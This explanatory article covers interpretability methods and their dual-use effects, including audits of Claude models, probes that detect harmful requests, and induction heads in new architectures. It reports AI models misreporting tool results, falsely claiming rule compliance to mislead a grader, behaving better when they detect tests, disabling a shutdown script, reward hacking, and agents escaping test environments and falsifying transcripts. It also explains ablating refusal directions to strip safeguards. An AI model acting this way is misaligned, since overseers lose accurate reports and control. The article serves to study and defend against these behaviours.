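# Dual-Use Effects of Interpretability Research

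## Reading and changing what happens inside a language model

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Engineers design the procedure by which a neural network learns from data, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. Training encodes those rules in the network's weights, often billions of numbers, and engineers can almost never say how these numbers produce a given answer. Many interpretability researchers are motivated by safety, because a model can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and its answers alone may not reveal the problem.

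The research is dual-use, meaning that the same methods and findings can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The term comes from export control, where it covers goods with both civilian and military uses. For example, knowing which part of a network produces refusals of harmful requests would let a developer strengthen that part, but would also let someone else remove it. How much this matters depends on what the methods can do and who can use them.

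*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, traces interpretability research back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread its representation of a concept over many units. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what an image classifier had learned, and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Similar work on language models followed, and by mid-2024 researchers could extract recognisable concepts from models with billions of weights. Much of this recent work is called mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the causes of a behaviour inside the network.

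### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Nearly all the models that interpretability researchers study, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding, which may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

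The lists then pass through a stack of layers. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so the list for "it" can take on information from the list for "the dog" a few words earlier. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts.

Neither part overwrites the list it receives. Each computes a result and adds it on, so the list at any depth is a running sum:

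h at layer ℓ = embedding + everything that the attention and MLP parts of layers 1 to ℓ have added

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel through which the layers pass information to one another, and which does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final step turns the sum into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

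An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. For a longer piece of text, researchers often take the activation for the last token. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can inspect it halfway through the model and find what earlier layers have added. The researcher can also add something to it, and the later layers will process the addition exactly as they process the rest of the sum.

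A single entry in an activation rarely means anything by itself. Individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated concepts, and there is no reason to expect entries in the residual stream to be different. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match, and the model would behave as before. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. They usually assume that a feature is a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all the entries, and that the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly independent directions than dimensions, which may be how models represent so many concepts. Most of the methods below rely on the assumption that features are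 directions, which holds well for some concepts and fails for others. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. The researcher collects texts with known labels, say formal and informal letters, runs them through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a list of weights w and an offset b. From then on the probe takes in an activation h and gives out a score:

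score = w·h + b

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A positive score means the property is probably present. For a model whose activations have 10,000 entries, the probe consists of 10,001 numbers, so using it takes very little computation compared with running the model.

Probes can find only what somebody has thought to label. A good score proves only that the information is present, since later layers may never use it. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting accidental patterns in its training data. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend a method that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, which involves training the same kind of probe on random labels and measuring how much better the real one does.

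A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It takes in an activation h and gives out a long list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, together with a reconstruction ĥ, which is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. In the standard version, training minimises

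‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. A person or another language model then looks at the texts on which each feature is most active and names the feature.

The rewriting loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depends on the texts used to build it. Autoencoders trained on general training text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one.

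### Steering and ablation

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. It takes in an activation h, a vector v of the same length and a strength α, and gives out a new activation

h′ = h + αv

from which the remaining layers carry on. The model's weights stay as they were, and without the vector the model behaves as before. The vector can be the weights of a probe or the direction of an autoencoder feature. A common recipe is simpler still: average the activations for texts that show a trait, average those for texts that lack it, and subtract.

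Ablation removes one internal component's contribution to see what it does. It takes in a component, for example one of the parallel units ("heads") of an attention layer, or a direction in the activations, and gives out the model's behaviour without it. For a direction w, the researcher subtracts from h exactly as much of w as it contains:

h̃ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

If the model gets worse at some task, the component was contributing to that task. If nothing changes, the researcher has learned less, because networks often carry the same information by several routes.

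In a toy example with three-number activations, formal sentences have the average activation (3, 1, 2) and informal ones (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the informal average from the formal one gives a formality vector v = (2, 0, 2). A probe fitted to the same sentences might have w = (1, 0, 1) and b = −3, which would give the formal average a score of 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 and the informal average a score of 1 + 0 − 3 = −2.

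Now the model processes "hey, can u send me that file", and its activation is h = (1.5, 2, 0.5). The probe's score is 1.5 + 0.5 − 3 = −1, which means informal. Adding half of the formality vector (α = 0.5) gives h′ = (2.5, 2, 1.5), and the score becomes 2.5 + 1.5 − 3 = 1, which means formal. The middle number, which might have to do with files, stays the same. Ablating the direction w would instead turn h into (0.5, 2, −0.5), with a score of −3. Every sentence would then score −3, so the probe could no longer be used to distinguish formal from informal sentences.

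Adding αv always raises the score by α(w·v), here 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the jump from −1 to 1 is not evidence that the model will write more formally. To learn whether the direction affects the model's writing, the researcher has to let the later layers run and read the reply. If the replies grow more formal as α increases, the model does use that direction, so steering can test probes as well as control the model. Real vectors often disturb other features too, and a vector that works on one kind of text or one model may fail on another.

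### Who can use these methods

All four methods require white-box access, the ability to read or change a model's weights and activations, not only its inputs and outputs. Developers have this access to their own models. So does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are public and can be run and modified. The developer cannot take back copies that others already have. A customer who uses a closed model through a website or programming interface exchanges text with it, and can read or steer its activations only in the ways the provider allows.

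*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for tracing how a model arrives at its answer to a single prompt. The paper argues that the method enables no new attacks on closed models because it needs the weights and activations. The remaining worry is that someone could use such findings to locate and alter the safety-relevant parts of an open-weight model. But findings of this kind may also be usable against closed models, even though the method itself is not. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study that used a model's internal representation of refusal to search for inputs that avoid triggering it. If such an input is ordinary text, anyone can paste it into a closed model's chat window. Whether it would work there depends on how similar the two models are internally, and the evidence on that is mixed.

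### Four kinds of effect

Dual-use effects of interpretability fall into four groups, which differ in who acts and who bears the harm.

Interpretability can make models better or cheaper. Sharkey and colleagues suggest it might do so by finding computations that a model can skip without changing its output, choosing more useful training data, and adjusting only the components that matter for a task. Developers profit directly from these gains, but everyone could be harmed indirectly if more capable systems arrive before the means of controlling them. Some advocates count such gains as a reason to fund the field. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues for federal funding on the grounds that understanding AI systems would make them safer and let the United States deploy them sooner in military, intelligence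 and other high-stakes work.

Interpretability research can also weaken safeguards. Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, but someone who has the model's weights and knows which internal direction represents refusal can ablate that direction to weaken the refusals. The people who do this are usually outside the organization that developed the model, and the model is usually open-weight.

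A third effect is the exposure of private information. A probe trained on texts labeled with their writers' age, health or politics will estimate the same traits for a new user, provided that the activations contain that information. Barez and colleagues list auditing for sensitive information among the proper uses of probes, but someone snooping on users could make the same measurement. Either person would need access to the activations, which for a closed model is limited to the provider and anyone it lets in.

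Steering vectors also allow hidden control over a model's behaviour. Somebody may come across an instruction written in a prompt, but a steering vector shows up in the conversation only through its influence on the replies. A company could use one to tilt a model towards a product or an opinion, and the user would have only the replies to judge by. Sharkey and colleagues warn in general terms that companies might use interpretability to serve their own interests at the expense of safety, and note that corporate research teams, which strongly influence the field, publish selectively.

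### Three terms for weighing the effects

A list of possible harms is not enough to determine whether a piece of research does more harm than good. Arguments about this question often use three terms.

A capabilities externality is an unintended contribution of safety research to making AI systems more capable. The phrase comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), whose examples include work on truthfulness. A project meant to make a model truthful may do so partly by making it more accurate, and accuracy is a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that capability has mixed effects on safety, not that it is bad in itself, so a better score on a safety test may not mean lower risk overall.

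Differential progress means advancing safety faster than the capabilities it must keep up with. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring it by testing each new method on both its safety goal and something that tracks general ability. A method passes if, for example, it makes an image classifier better at flagging unfamiliar inputs without changing its ordinary accuracy. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that developers should not claim improved safety unless they have made differential progress.

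*Representation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on steering, argues in a self-assessment that its method does not broadly improve general capabilities, because it leaves the underlying model fixed and only nudges its behaviour. This fairly describes adding a vector to an activation, but it does not cover what engineers might later build on the findings. It also has no bearing on safeguards, privacy or hidden control, where nudging a model's behaviour can be enough to cause harm.

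Marginal risk is the more useful term for those effects. It means the risk a finding or release adds beyond what existing means already allow. If a few hours of further training already strip the refusals from an open-weight model, a new way of ablating them adds risk only to the extent that it saves time, money or skill. The same reasoning applies to privacy. A provider that stores a conversation can already have another model search it for clues about the user, so a probe adds only what could not be learned from the text, or would take more effort or money to learn that way.

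## What access to internals has done for safety

The benefits of interpretability, like its risks, should be judged against what is possible without access to a model's internals. A developer can already test how a model behaves and read its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many recent models produce before answering. Access to activations helps to the extent that it reveals something those methods miss, or reveals it more efficiently. As of December 2026, the best evidence of such a benefit comes from auditing models before release and detecting harmful requests once the models are in use.

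### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gives out a few short paragraphs of text instead of a score or a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA squeezes an activation through a narrow channel and then tries to rebuild it, but here the channel is ordinary language. Two copies of the model under study do the work:

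1. The researchers run text through the original model and save an activation h from one layer, usually somewhere past the middle.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of one token's embedding, inside a prompt that asks for a description. It writes an explanation z of less than 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only z and computes an activation ĥ from it.
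4. Training adjusts both copies to make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² smaller.

The reconstructor can learn directly from its mistakes, because the right answer h is known. The verbaliser has no correct explanation to imitate, so it learns by reinforcement learning: it writes explanations, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely. The researchers track progress with the score

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

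where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Both copies first practise on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text leading up to each activation. That typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure does not reward explanations for being true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that looks like nonsense to people, and in some early runs without the practice stage, the text did become garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to come from the ordinary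 meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. The model then often rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were barely coherent.

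### Audits of Claude

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the NLA explanations referred to a user whose first language was "really" Russian, even before the word "vodka", the only plausible hint in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. A search for mismatched languages would probably have found them too, if someone had thought to run one.

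In another case, the researchers rigged Opus 4.6's code tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that figure. The explanations referred to deception only at the misreported answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method, which estimates how much individual features contribute to an output, also indicated that the earlier answer influenced the output more than the tool's result.

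The same paper reports a finding from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had used none. A careful reader could have caught the false statement from the script alone, but the NLA explanations also suggested its purpose, describing the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task.

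The audits also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the results hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of this awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test in any of them. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on Anthropic's website.

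These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one explanation referred to a test, so a larger sample would have raised the percentages. Sampling can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In a scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test. The measure cannot be checked against a known answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether it changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness, fell when they steered away from it, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. They concede that probes, or asking the model afterwards, might detect the same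 awareness.

Steering can help show what a model would do if it did not recognise a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case involving an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, largely because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When a team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Steering can disturb other features, so the rate in real use may differ, but without access to activations Anthropic might have accepted the 0% as accurate.

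### A benchmark with a known answer

Case studies show the successes that researchers chose to write up. For a more systematic test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training texts included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits.

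Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any configuration. Even with an NLA, the agent failed at least 85% of the time, and earlier work had helped the researchers choose which layer to train the NLA on by locating a relevant feature there. NLAs from a later layer picked up individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

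An ordinary text search did as well when the agent could search the right data. Agents with access to the documents from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once, and adding an NLA brought no benefit. Agents that could also search the data from later training stages did worse, because they mostly searched the later data, and an NLA did help them. NLAs seem most useful when the incriminating data is missing, rare or hard to find, as may well be true in a real case of misalignment.

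Investigators also have to allow for errors in NLA explanations, which sometimes include invented details, such as a sentence about a white jacket that the text never contained. Broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Because the verbaliser is a full language model, it might also infer things that the activation does not contain, which a simple linear probe is less able to do.

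Compute requirements also limit the method. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end AI chips. The NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic has released the code, along with trained NLAs for several open models. The explanations can also reveal traits of users, such as their occupation.

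### Probes that watch for harmful requests

Probes are cheap enough to run on every request because they use activations the model already computes. Using a second language model of similar ability to check all requests could double a provider's costs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes now running in Gemini. The best probes in the paper performed about as well as language models used as classifiers, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

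A long prompt produces many activations, so the probe has to combine many scores into one. Averaging all the scores fails when a short harmful request sits in the middle of hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares it with a probe that averages everything and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job.

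| Error | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another AI model missed | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

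Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million requests are short attacks and the rest are ordinary coding requests. At these error rates, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the attacks but also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When Flash handled about 8% of the requests, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The researchers add that their techniques do little against attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

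Anthropic has built a similar system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The first stage passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. In a trial on real traffic that did not affect users, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Because most traffic is harmless, this mainly means fewer false alarms, and it does not measure how many attacks got through. The system's computing overhead was more than 40 times lower than that of running a separate classifier on every exchange, and eight times lower than that of a two-stage system without probes. The second comparison is a better estimate of what the probes contribute.

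### Why two leading teams changed course

Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks by breaking them down into understandable parts and explaining how those parts produce behaviour. Both have since turned to more immediate problems. Google DeepMind's team announced its "pragmatic" turn in December 2025, when Neel Nanda and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

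Much of the disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, which the team had worked on for a large part of 2024. The researchers had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but the classifiers mostly did not. Autoencoders also did not beat plain steering vectors at suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. Nanda and colleagues still consider autoencoders useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for. For other problems, they recommend choosing a task with a measurable result and first trying the methods that take the least effort, whether or not these involve the model's internals.

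In one of their own investigations, the researchers needed only the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. From its reasoning, the researchers concluded that it was confused by two incompatible instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to give the shutdown priority, the model always complied. Behaviour that might have looked like a drive for self-preservation had a harmless explanation, which they found without examining the model's activations.

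Some critics of the pragmatic turn worry that it will crowd out the open-ended research that produces breakthroughs. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might happen, and they disagree among themselves about how much basic science to do. But they think researchers already favour basic science more than its results justify.

Simple interpretability methods can also do well. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered the behaviour of open-weight models about as well as trained methods do, using individual units and no extra training. The units usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

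An incident in July 2026 supports the case for reading what models write. AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report as saying that OpenAI's current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Outside investigators then worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Some agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and the investigators found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

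Anthropic's interpretability team expects written reasoning to become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also points to a growing need to investigate incidents, where the central question is often why a model acted as it did. The team's plans therefore include monitoring activations for misaligned behaviour that does not show in the text.

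Some evidence suggests that such monitoring can work. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports on probes for reward hacking, or earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The study covered three open-weight models on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. The probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

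## Induction heads and the design of new architectures

Interpretability findings can also help engineers design more capable models. The best-documented example is induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic found in small transformers in 2021 and studied further in 2022, partly in the hope of making models safer. By the end of 2022, a group based mainly at Stanford had used the finding to test new architectures. Several later designs process long texts with less computation than a standard transformer, and some of the largest open-weight models now use layers related to them. How far this counts as a capabilities externality depends on how much of it would have happened without the interpretability research.

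### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which such a head makes "sat" more likely. If each word is one token, the mechanism works as follows:

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The activation at "sat" now carries a mark showing that "cat" came before.
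2. When the model reaches the second "cat", a head in a later layer searches the earlier positions for a mark that matches "cat", and finds it at "sat".
3. This later head, the induction head proper, copies "sat" and raises its score as the next token.

An induction head searches for marks that an earlier layer leaves on each token to record which token came before it, so the mechanism needs at least two layers. The head repeats whatever followed the current token earlier in the text and does not rely on memorised phrases, so it also works for pairs of words that never occurred together in training.

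Olsson and colleagues studied how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights. They measured this ability by comparing the model's loss (its penalty for giving the correct token a low probability) at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. Transformers with two or more layers acquired most of this ability during one short period of training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

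Later ablations extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance level on an artificial prediction task. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

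### A recall test for new architectures

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. State space models (SSMs) avoid this by reading the text in order and keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state:

x at position i = A · (x at position i − 1) + B · (u at position i)

y at position i = C · (x at position i) + D · (u at position i)

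Here u is the input, x the state and y the output. Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D, which are the same at every position. By 2022, SSMs had done very well on audio and time series but still trailed transformers on language.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tried small models on two artificial tasks. They took the idea from Olsson and colleagues, who had argued that skills of this kind account for most in-context learning. In the induction task, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. Associative recall is similar, but the model has to remember several pairs:

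a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a → ?

The answer is 2, the number that followed "a" the first time. A transformer can find it with an induction head, because the mark at "2" shows that "a" came before it. Fu and colleagues concluded that existing SSMs lacked two abilities this task requires: remembering the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens at different positions. With the same A and B at every position, an SSM layer cannot store the 2 and ignore the 4 based on which token came before each.

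Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to supply both abilities. It combines two SSMs with two multiplications:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diagonal(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are the input multiplied by three separate learned matrices, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The shift SSM stores the last few inputs, so it can pass on what came one position earlier. The diagonal SSM can hold a value for the rest of the text. The table traces a simplified unit of H3 that handles the letter "a".

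| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token was "a" (K, shifted) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number at this position (V) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Product of the two rows above | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running sum (diagonal SSM) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| This token is "a" (Q) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
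| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first multiplication lets only the 2 into memory, and the second outputs it when "a" appears again. Other units do the same for "b", "c" and "d". The shifted K serves the same purpose as the mark that the first attention head leaves in a transformer.

### What H3 gained

Fu and colleagues then trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Lower perplexity is better. The table shows these results beside the scores on the artificial tasks. S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS) are earlier SSM designs. The task scores come from two-layer models, and the perplexities come from 12-layer models with about 125 million weights.

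| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | – |

H3 narrowed the perplexity gap to the transformer from more than 3 points to 0.4. When Fu and colleagues put attention back into two of the twelve layers, the hybrid beat the transformer by one point. Their largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion weights, reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a standard collection of training text, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size.

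The same results are also reasons to doubt the tests. S4D did better than GSS on both tasks but worse on real text. A hybrid built from GSS layers, which had failed the tests, improved on the transformer by 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 for the H3 hybrid. At this scale, a couple of attention layers made up for nearly all of H3's advantage over GSS.

H3 saves computation by replacing attention's comparisons between tokens. For a text of N tokens, computation grows with N² in an attention layer and with N log N in an H3 layer. At 1,024 tokens, N² is about a million and N log₂ N is about 10,000. At 32,768 tokens, the figures are about a billion and 490,000. These figures leave out constant factors and the rest of the model, so the practical gains were far smaller. With prompts of 1,536 tokens, a hybrid with 1.3 billion weights generated 1,240 tokens per second, while a comparable transformer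 generated 520. SSMs had scaled this way before H3, but they ran slowly on AI chips. Fu and colleagues also had to write a faster algorithm for them, which was not based on research into induction heads.

### From Hyena to Based

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) replaced H3's SSMs with long convolutions, which combine each position with all earlier ones using learned weights that depend on the distance between them. They describe their tests as grounded in mechanistic interpretability and cite the work on induction heads. They made the tests harder by using larger vocabularies and much longer texts. In a recall test with 131,000 tokens, Hyena was right 97.2% of the time and H3 0.6%. On the Pile, a Hyena model with about 355 million weights roughly matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation, by their count.

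Ten months later, a group that included some of the same researchers found that such scores had been misleading. For *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and examined which tokens the new architectures predicted badly. They focused on tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text but seldom in training, such as the surname when a full name is repeated. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the newer designs. A transformer with 125 million weights had a perplexity of 2.16 on these tokens, while a slightly larger Hyena model had a perplexity of 5.00. Hyena was marginally better on all other tokens. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion weights recalled such pairs less well than a transformer a twentieth of its size.

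The earlier tests had missed this because they asked for one item at a fixed place and used a small vocabulary, whereas real text requires many recalls at varying distances. Arora and colleagues therefore proposed multi-query associative recall, in which the model sees a series of pairs and then has to complete several of them:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, then A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

Hyena and H3 struggle to recall which number followed a letter earlier in a sequence, because they combine positions by fixed rules while the distance back to the letter's earlier occurrence varies. Adding attention only where a pair of tokens recurred closed most of the gap with Transformers.

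Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, published in the same month, make the treatment of each token depend on its content. They say that they built on intuition from two artificial tasks, one of them the induction task, and derived the basic block of their architecture from H3. Dao had also worked on H3 and Hyena. In its simplest form, Mamba's rule for updating the state h with a new token x is

new h = (1 − g) · old h + g · x

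where g is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from x. If g is near 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its memory. If g is near 1, it overwrites the memory with the token. A two-layer Mamba model trained on the induction task with 256 tokens solved it perfectly with more than a million. In ordinary language modelling, Mamba models did about as well as transformers of twice their size.

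Gu and Dao acknowledge an older source for the same rule in the gates of recurrent neural networks, the standard for language before transformers. SSM designers had kept their matrices fixed mainly because it made training fast, and much of Mamba's contribution is an algorithm that lets them vary without losing that speed.

Recall remained a weakness. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) used the multi-query test from *Zoology* to design an architecture called Based. It combines linear attention, which has a fixed-size memory, with ordinary attention over a window of about 64 recent tokens. At 1.3 billion weights, Based had a perplexity of 7.43, close to Mamba's 7.48 and a strong transformer's 7.26. But on a test of finding information in documents, the transformer scored 73%, Based 24% and Mamba 13%.

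Arora and colleagues also proved that a recurrent model can solve multi-query recall only if its memory grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. A model that has to look up arbitrary details in a long document therefore needs either a growing memory, which attention has, or a way to determine in advance which details to keep.

### Which current models use such layers

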